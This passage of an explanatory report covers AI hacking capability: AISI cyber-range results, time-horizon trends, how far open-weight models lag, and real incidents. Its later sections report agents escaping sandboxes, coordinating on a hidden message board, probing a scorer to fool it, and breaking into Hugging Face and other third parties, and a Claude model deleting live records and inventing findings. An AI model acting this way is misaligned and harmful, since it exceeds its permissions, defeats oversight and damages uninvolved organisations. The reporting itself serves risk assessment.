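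The agents were noisy here too, repeatedly setting off honeypots and leaving warnings in the logs, as one would expect from the NCSC's findings. Antivirus software was less of an obstacle, because when it deleted a malicious file, the agents could alter the file and quickly regain access. A defence that only recognises known threats may work less well against an agent than against older malicious software, which can't adapt.

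These scores probably understate what the models could do. Each task had a two-hour limit, and those inside the networks were also limited to 500 steps. The benchmark also leaves out phishing, cloud accounts and attacks on Windows domains, which many companies use to manage their staff's accounts and computers.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a much harder range. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. AISI wanted to test whether a model could find a route through a well-designed network with "no intentionally planted route to compromise" (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

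Zorz (2026) describes the set-up in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The company keeps its corporate, management and research systems in three separate Windows environments. Administrators use a dedicated computer for their most sensitive work, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and automated software on the machines looks for malicious activity. The agent started on a machine with standard attack tools and a connection to the network, but no login details or internet access. AISI told it only that its goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

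GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, reached the goal in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did so in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

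GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in a row on the range are unlikely to be luck. If its true success rate there were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of such a streak.

Headlines focused on the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so the newer model was almost three times as fast and cost less than half as much. Some reports also compared the five hours with the five months AISI needed to build the range, but as Thesis9 points out, this compares building a test with passing it. AISI has not published a time for human experts attacking Zero Energy, so these results don't show whether the models were faster than people.

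The models also worked in a way that AISI had not seen in any of its earlier ranges. Zorz reports that they formed hypotheses about the services protecting the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Models use much the same process of guessing and checking to find flaws in a single program, but here they applied it to a network and combined what they learned from different systems. The agents in AgentCyberRange had failed to do something similar six months earlier, although the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

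AISI had expected the range to remain difficult for longer. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that the models "blew through" the institute's new tests the first time. The announcement covered only OpenAI's models. A week later, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that neither model had completed AISI's hardest range. Mythos 5 dates from June and is not Anthropic's most capable model, so this result doesn't show how other developers' best models compare with OpenAI's.

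### Was the network really secure?

The objection about planted routes largely doesn't apply to Zero Energy. Its designers tried to leave no weaknesses, so the models can't have succeeded by recognising one left for them. Much of the objection about weak security doesn't apply either, because the network followed many standard defensive practices and experts had reviewed it before the test.

However, AISI had turned off a set of Windows security features, including one that protects stored login secrets, because they did not work well on the simulated machines. This may have mattered a lot, since the agent had to prove its success by recovering a secret belonging to the main administrator account. The systems also lacked any updates issued since the start of September, so they were at least ten weeks out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Such a delay isn't unusual, given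 how slowly the organisations in Verizon's data fixed their flaws.

These gaps may explain why the result seems to conflict with another test of GPT-6 Astra, in which Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Zero Energy was well protected by the standards of most companies, but it was not fully hardened because some defences were not switched on.

Zero Energy's size and design also make it hard to generalise from. It is smaller than most corporate networks and runs entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services for at least some of their accounts and security. It has no real users or forgotten old systems. A real network would offer an intruder more ways in, including staff who can be tricked, but it would also be larger and more confusing to search, so it isn't clear whether it would be easier or harder to attack.

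### Did the models break in?

AISI meant the models to start outside the company's network and break in. But it misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first taking over the outward-facing machines. The models still had no login details. AISI describes this position as assumed compromise, as if an intruder already had a foothold inside.

The Zero Energy test skipped the initial break-in, so it doesn't show that the models can get into a well-defended company from the internet. Nor does it test Woodward and Rogoyski's claim that AI doesn't get attackers into organisations with sound basic security. The result does undermine the hope that good internal security will stop an AI agent after it gets in, although the router mistake may have given the models a better starting position than a real intruder would have on, for example, a receptionist's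 laptop.

How much this limit matters depends on how hard it is to get a foothold, which isn't very hard for many attackers. The HSE's attackers needed only one opened spreadsheet, and ransomware groups can buy access. For them, the stage that Zero Energy tested is the one that still takes skilled labour. Real networks also have misconfigured routers, and the people who built this network specifically to be secure missed this one. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test the two situations separately, with one starting point outside the network and another on a machine inside it.

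### Could an ordinary user do this?

AISI tested all three models with OpenAI's cyber safeguards disabled. Someone using the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra would face refusals and monitoring, and OpenAI offers a more permissive version only to approved security specialists. The tests therefore set an upper limit on what a member of the public could get from the model. How much less they would get in practice depends on the safeguards.

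In other respects the results are more of a lower limit on what the models can do. Zorz lists changes that could improve the results, such as a larger budget, better software around the model and a human expert to steer it. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A skilled group using Astra as an assistant might achieve more than Astra did alone.

The goal was also fairly narrow. The models had to gain control of the research systems, and the run ended once they did. They didn't have to steal valuable data or lock thousands of machines without alerting anyone. Administrative control makes these steps much easier, but a criminal would still have had to carry them out.

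### What would live defenders change?

The biggest difference between Zero Energy and a well-run company is that, although the range had automated protection, it had no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and respond to them. In a real company, such a team could disconnect a machine, change passwords or shut the intruder out altogether. Beaumont Hospital's response to the Conti attack shows how effective this can be.

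Current models may struggle against live defenders. The NCSC and researchers at Fudan both found AI agents easy to detect, though the agents used models older than GPT-6 Astra. In Irregular's tests, Astra was barely better than Sol at evading detection. Zero Energy gave the models no reason to avoid detection, so it doesn't show whether they could.

Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* also offers some direct evidence from tests of automated defence. During attacks, an AI defender responded at machine speed by closing off connections and changing the network's rules. The attackers' success rate fell to 0% in the best set-up but only to 55% in the worst. Alias Robotics is a security company promoting its own approach, so these figures need independent confirmation.

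Many organisations don't have defenders like that. In 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reported on exercises in which its own human testers attacked two critical infrastructure organisations. The testers gained control of the central Windows systems at both, and only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Two organisations are too few to estimate how common this is, but the exercises show that having a security team doesn't guarantee a response.

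Speed also makes the defenders' job harder. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took less than a day, while Mandiant's clients took a median of 14 days to detect a break-in. The comparison is somewhat unfair to defenders, because many of the intruders in Mandiant's cases were trying to stay hidden, and a noisy agent should be easier to catch. But a team that detects the agent still has to respond within hours, including at night and at weekends. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC urged organisations to review their risk assessments.

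## How fast is the ability growing, and how soon does it reach models anyone can download?

GPT-6 Astra, which finished Zero Energy reliably, came only two months after GPT-5.6 Sol, which never finished it. But a single range measures a trend poorly, because every model too weak to finish it gets the same result. Researchers therefore often use the time horizon, which gives both older and newer models an informative score. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

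### How to estimate a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, estimates time horizons for software engineering, and AISI does the same for cybersecurity. AISI uses its suite of short, self-contained security tasks and proceeds in five steps:

1. It gives each task a length, meaning the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.
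2. A model attempts the tasks, using at most 2.5 million tokens on each.
3. AISI compares the model's success rate on short tasks with its success rate on long ones.
4. From this it estimates the length of task at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. This length is the model's time horizon.
5. It repeats the process for the best models of each period and fits an exponential curve to the results, which gives a doubling time.

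Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. This means the model should succeed about four times out of five on tasks that resemble those in AISI's suite and would take an expert 16 minutes. The model itself may take more or less time. The figure also doesn't show how much performance varies between tasks, since models fail at some things people do quickly but easily complete others that people find hard.

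The horizons also depend on the 80% success threshold. At 50%, every model's horizon would be longer, because a model can succeed half the time on harder tasks. The 50% figure might matter more for an attacker who can easily retry, and the 80% figure for one who expects to get caught after a single failure.

### Eight months, then less than five

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, at both the 50% and the 80% threshold. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the 80% threshold for the period since late 2024. That is when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

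These rates soon produce very different results. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, doubling every 8 months gives about 45 minutes after one year and about two hours after two years. Doubling every 4.7 months gives about 94 minutes after one year and about nine hours after two years. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast. AISI likewise warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

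Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either rate implied. AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

The estimated doubling time nearly halved in three months, which is reason for some suspicion, especially since the estimate is based on only a few models and one unusually good model could skew it. AISI checked for this by leaving out each model in turn. The doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it doesn't depend on any single model. The November estimate is weaker because it was based on even fewer models.

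### Where the measurement breaks down

AISI names several problems with the tasks that leaving out models can't reveal. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. A different six might have been easier or harder for AI. AISI also has few human timings for these six, and another group of experts might have been faster or slower.

The best models have reached the top of this scale. GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview's perfect record on the six long tasks, solving five every time and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. AISI can estimate a model's 80% horizon well only if it has tasks on which the model starts to fail, and it has almost none for these models. Their horizons are clearly long, but AISI would need harder tasks to measure them.

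The limit of 2.5 million tokens exists partly because success rates without it are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. But results under the limit understate what models can do. Newer models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones do, so the results may also understate how fast the ability is growing.

### Do other measurements agree?

METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months on software tasks since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. This fits Anthropic's view that hacking skill is largely a by-product of programming skill.

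Independent studies have also estimated the doubling time for cybersecurity. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports about 5 months, measured in June 2025 across five benchmarks. A later study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, involved ten professional security experts. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

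The estimates of the horizons themselves agree much less well. Peters put the 50% horizon of the best models at 6 minutes in June 2025. Lyptus put it at about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February 2026. At Peters's growth rate, 6 minutes would have become only about 18 in those eight months. Most of the difference probably comes from the tasks and test set-ups, so comparing horizons from different testers makes little sense.

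The growth rates are more trustworthy because each group compares models on its own tasks. But all of these groups measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. If that is a poor measure of difficulty for AI, their growth rates could all be wrong in the same direction.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The most capable models in AISI's tests have always been closed-weight, and open-weight models reach similar scores some months later. To measure this lag, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) looks for a closed model that performs about as well as a given open model and counts the months between their releases.

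For open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. For two Chinese models from 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, it was 4 to 7 months. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at the time of the tests.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest match on 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
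| Progress on The Last Ones | About as far as Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | Less far than Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of a 100-million-token attempt on a range | $46 (Opus 4.5 and 4.6: $85) | $1.19 (Opus 4.5 and 4.6: $85) |
| Cost per short task that both models always solved | $6.12 (Opus 4.6: $15.17) | $0.28 (Opus 4.5: $12.50) |

The open models were further behind on the simulated network than on the short tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long task. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence of the lag than the short tasks because it has so few.

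For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra attempts are an advantage on tasks the cheaper model can do, but are worth little if they all stall in the same place. This comparison uses the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

The lag between open and closed models can shrink in months without the gap in ability narrowing. If closed models double their time horizon every 8 months, an open model 8 months behind can handle tasks half as long. If the doubling time falls to 4.7 months, an open model only 4.7 months behind can still handle tasks just half as long. How much open models have gained on closed ones therefore depends on how fast closed models were improving in 2025, and AISI's two estimates of that rate differ.

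### Why a release can't be undone

Tightening filters, banning users or withdrawing a model has no effect on a copy that someone has already downloaded. The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version, but people can keep using the old one and sharing it. AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible".

Many people want open-weight models for this same independence from the developer. A hospital can run one without sending patient data to another company, and researchers can study the model's inner workings. Governments disagree about whether to restrict the release of these models.

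Jack Clark argues in *Import AI 465* that most AI policy assumes governments can control access through a small number of companies, and that powerful open-weight models invalidate this assumption. Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose closed-weight models compete with open ones, but this doesn't affect whether his argument is sound.

But downloading a model is easier than running it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill about 2.8 terabytes of memory, almost 90 times what a laptop with 32 gigabytes has. Few criminals own suitable hardware. The rest can rent it or use a company that hosts the model. A host could in principle watch for misuse, but customers can choose among hosts, which users of a closed-weight model often can't do.

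### Kimi K3 could attack networks but not finish exploits

AISI's July analysis did not cover Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July. A separate preliminary assessment by UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models. That put Kimi K3 roughly level with Opus 4.6, a closed model from five months earlier, which had averaged 16.

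Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, above GLM-5.2's 24%, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading US models scored 76%. Those models managed to run arbitrary code on about half of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern. Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at multi-stage attacks because it kept track of several systems and recovered from setbacks, but it had no verified success on FrontierCyber. GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model from the same month, solved 34 FrontierCyber challenges when Irregular later compared it with Astra.

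The Decoder suggests that distillation (training one model on another's outputs) might explain the weak exploit results. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks, so those outputs would contain plenty of programming but few exploits.

If this explanation is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones. But the explanation is a guess, and it relies on an accusation of distillation. It also fits poorly with the idea that models learn to write exploits as a by-product of learning to code, because then open models that copied closed models' programming skill should have picked up more of their exploit-writing skill too.

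### Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a closed model from June

Moonshot AI released an improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. On 8 December AISI reported that the model performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new ranges with stronger security than the older ones. No open-weight model had reached that level before.

One of the new ranges, Doing Life, simulates a small company that follows basic security guidance. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, describes a network with antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods switched off. The attack starts inside the network and takes 23 steps. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On average, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached step 20 and Mythos 5 reached step 19.

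In a harder version, Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside the network without any login details. It has to break in first, which it didn't have to do in the runs on Zero Energy, the third range. AISI did, however, provide a vulnerable website as a way in. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts, while Mythos 5 got no further than step 21. Both models failed all 12 of their attempts on Zero Energy.

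These numbers are too small to show which model is better. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The average step counts are more informative, and they support AISI's conclusion that the models are comparable. AISI did not test whether Kimi K3.1 Pro had also caught up at writing exploits, which had been Kimi K3's main weakness.

Each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). Attackers would also have to pay for failed attempts. If those cost the same, the success rate of 3 in 10 on Doing Life means about $140 per success, and the rate of 1 in 10 on the harder version means about $420. These are still small sums, but the ranges had no defenders, who might have cut the attempts short.

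AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro exactly as Moonshot AI offers it to anyone, and it refused none of the tasks. Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards disabled, but very few people can use it that way. For an attacker blocked by the closed models' safeguards, an open-weight model may already be the most useful one available, even if it is months behind in ability.

### Could the tests understate open models?

AISI thinks its July results probably understated the open models' ability slightly, because it made no special effort to find the instructions and software that would get the most out of each one. This could matter a lot for a model that behaves unusually, such as one that works well in short sessions but loses track in long ones. Attackers who rely on one model have time to learn its quirks.

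Token limits might also put some open models at a disadvantage. A model that needs more tokens than its rivals for the same step runs out sooner, even if its tokens are much cheaper. A comparison at equal cost would favour DeepSeek V4-Pro far more than AISI's comparison at equal tokens does. But when AISI repeated its short tasks with 20 times as many tokens, it matched the open models with the same closed ones as before, so the limit does not explain the lag on those tasks. It might explain more of the lag on the ranges, where attempts are longer.

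People can also train an open-weight model further after its release. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025), OpenAI trained its own open model, gpt-oss, on capture-the-flag tasks to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. The resulting model still performed worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models at the time. This is some evidence that extra training doesn't easily close the gap with closed models, but it comes from a test of one much weaker model, run by the company that wanted to release it.

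Epoch AI's estimate of the lag is slightly longer than AISI's. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry applies Epoch AI's index of cyber ability to GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, and finds that it matches the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Public scores can overstate a model's ability. Clark noticed some brittleness in Kimi K3 and suspected that Moonshot AI had tuned it to do well on popular benchmarks.

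In October, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. But the experiment shows that by autumn people could produce serious working exploits with an open-weight model, although the July benchmark results for Kimi K3 might have suggested otherwise.

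### When might open models reach Astra's level?

In July AISI warned that its estimate of the lag did not show whether open models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. By December open models had repeated much of the improvement on networks, and AISI judged that the gap had "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5 and became available to download a month later.

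If a lag of 4 to 7 months also applied to GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the dates would be March to June. In an assessment that Martin quotes, the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models at some point in 2027, which is compatible with these dates.

The lag could easily be longer this time. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a month after GPT-6 Astra and could not complete Zero Energy. An open-weight developer may need a large jump to close that gap, and such a jump may not come on schedule.

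People also disagree about how much the arrival of such models matters. Lambert, who writes about open models, considers GLM-5.3 the first to match the Mythos model that Anthropic withheld in April. More than a month after GLM-5.3 was released, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed, and argued that an open-weight Mythos would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert still largely held this view but admitted being nervous about it.

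## What AI-driven attacks have happened outside the laboratory?

Criminals and spies have used AI models in real break-ins since at least 2025, and in one espionage campaign a model did most of the hands-on work. Starting in July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI, and later at Anthropic and Meta, were found to have broken into real organisations, although nobody had told them to attack anyone outside the test.

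### From phishing emails to extortion

Until 2025, most of the AI misuse that companies and researchers documented helped attackers with routine work. Woodward and Rogoyski list better phishing emails (deceptive messages like the one that let intruders into Ireland's health service), faster development of malicious software, translation and research on targets. An early state example is Forest Blizzard, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) cites a 2024 Microsoft finding that the unit had used language models to research satellite communications and radar, both relevant to the war in Ukraine, and to help with scripts. Skilled hackers could have done all of this without AI, though using it presumably saved them time.

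By the summer of 2025, at least one criminal was using a model to help carry out intrusions. Particle News' *Anthropic details AI-driven extortion spree as it tightens safeguards on Claude* summarises Anthropic's account of an attacker who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. A person closely directed the operation, while the agent helped to explore networks, collect passwords and steal data. The agent also read the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. The demands ranged from about $75,000 to more than $500,000.

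### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that needed far less human direction. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

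The operators connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools and gave it targets. They claimed to work for security firms doing defensive tests, which deceived the model long enough to start the campaign. Several copies of Claude then worked at once, mapping each network, looking for vulnerabilities, writing exploits and reporting their findings. After an operator approved, the copies broke in, collected login details, worked out which systems those details opened, and copied and sorted the data.

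People chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring to attacking, when to use stolen login details on sensitive systems, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. Anthropic estimates from the timing and volume of requests that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. At the busiest times, it carried out several operations a second, too fast for a person to have typed each instruction.

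Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic considered this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, and in 2025 it probably was. GPT-6.2 Astra's success in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy suggests that the obstacle has since shrunk. But that test had a goal a computer could verify, whereas a spy who wants valuable documents has no automatic way to tell whether the model has found any.

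Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the affected organisations and the authorities. It has not named the victims or disclosed how much data the group took. It found signs that the group had handed its access to the victims' systems to other teams, in which case banning the accounts would not have ended the spying.

### Doubts about the campaign

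Some analysts were unimpressed by the tools, which were mostly open-source programs that any penetration tester might use. The analysts whom Woodward and Rogoyski cite thought the attacks were new in their orchestration and volume. Anthropic agrees with this description but concludes, more worryingly, that a group can now mount a large campaign without developing many tools of its own. The common tools are a good reason to doubt that Claude invented new kinds of attack, but a weaker reason to dismiss the campaign, since the gang that shut down Ireland's health service also relied on well-known techniques.

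Nearly all the evidence comes from one company, which is a harder objection to answer. Anthropic's report names no victim and includes no logs that outsiders could examine. The training company AI CERTs mentions researchers who urge caution because so little has been independently validated. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks, describes the group in its entry on the campaign as having a "likely China nexus", which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording. The entry seems to draw on Anthropic's account, so it isn't independent confirmation.

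The lack of outside evidence is understandable, because only the developer of a closed-weight model can see what its users ask for and spying victims rarely want publicity, but it still weakens Anthropic's account.

The 80–90% figure is also easy to misread, because it measures only Claude's share of the tactical work. Claude also made many of the smaller decisions, such as which systems to try stolen login details on, while people stepped in only at a few important points. No one knows how many of the 30 targets the group would have broken into without Claude, so we can't tell from this campaign how much uplift the model gave.

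### Criminals and states in 2026

In May 2026 Google's threat-intelligence team reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) says a criminal group wanted to use it in a mass attack. The exploit got around two-factor authentication, the second check many systems make after a password, in a popular open-source program for administering computers. The criminals' errors probably interfered with its use. Google told the program's maker, which issued a patch. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* adds that the discovery may have prevented the attack.

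Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google says AI-powered cyberattacks are already here* that state-backed groups linked to China, North Korea and Russia were also using AI in their operations. In *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, Larsen (2026), who works on Google's team, describes a shift from simple experimentation to use on an "industrial scale".

Anthropic published more cases in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The trade publication CyberScoop highlights three:

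- a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations
- breaches by people affiliated with ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding money
- an "exploit foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates

The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* also mentions links to Iran and Yemen, though not all the cases it covers are cyberattacks. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that people often oversaw the hands-on work and no longer did it themselves. If so, the division of labour in GTG-1002 had spread to criminals within a year.

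A few striking cases can't establish CyberScoop's reading of the report, which is that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. Anthropic warned, in a statement quoted by the broadcaster WDBO, that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel ones. It is also hard to tell how much damage the attackers did. Disrupting an operation stops further use of Claude but doesn't recover data the attackers already have.

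Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 gives a broader view of ordinary misuse. The most common activity was making attack tools such as malicious software, which 67.3% of the accounts did, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic concluded that its high-risk users differ from the rest in orchestration, the ability to get a model to run many parts of an attack together, and no longer in technical skill.

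### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 the company detected an intrusion, shut it down on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had carried out the intrusion.

OpenAI had been testing several models on ExploitGym, the set of 898 known flaws it later used to test Astra. A research model that the company never planned to release caused most of the trouble. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models ran with reduced safeguards because the test was meant to measure their full ability. The models were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

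OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Agents that got stuck on them kept trying. They found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet, and began searching other companies' systems for anything that might help. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among those 198.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. The agents used stolen login details and previously unknown flaws, ran commands on dozens of servers and took some private data. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other models, datasets or applications that customers use. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents also entered the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account at another service. Over the following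 week they attacked OpenAI itself and gained full administrative control of one of its research clusters.

OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It had missed several warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call let the test continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team removed some of the weaknesses and restarted the tests, but the managers in charge did not know what the other team had seen in May.

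The direct damage seems small for an intrusion of this size. OpenAI still called the incident a "warning shot" because agents had got around technical controls, worked together and attacked a company that no person had chosen as a target.

### What METR found

OpenAI invited METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study why the agents had behaved this way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents assigned work to others, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group.

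Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks without doing the work. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got the answers and disqualify cheats, so they set out to learn how it worked and how to fool it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have handed in their answers days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores.

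Hugging Face concluded that the intruder wanted the answers to a test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some agents did look for answers, but that the most common reason was to learn about the scorer. METR is probably right about the proportions, because Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its servers, while METR had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote along the way. That reasoning is useful evidence, though a model doesn't always write down what drives its behaviour.

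Some agents showed signs of recognising that they were going too far. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued. Another paused before running commands on Hugging Face's systems, until a third agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. At least one declined to take part.

The investigation was limited. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from what the report notes. Because there was so much material, the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. In an online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*,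 one reader criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent inquiry on such restrictive terms, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that US transport-accident investigators get.

The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the quality of the company's own investigation. METR's report therefore provides good evidence about the agents but little evidence about whether OpenAI had been careless.

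### Similar cases at Anthropic and Meta

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. On 30 July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three break-ins, and Anthropic later found a fourth. In each case, Claude was working on a capture-the-flag task. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

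| Model | What it did | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January 2026) | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and deleted records | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
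| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems ran within about an hour, then used stolen login details to enter a security company's database | No, it kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |

Unlike OpenAI's agents, each copy of Claude worked alone and used an internet connection that was already open. Most of Claude's methods were basic, such as guessing weak passwords.

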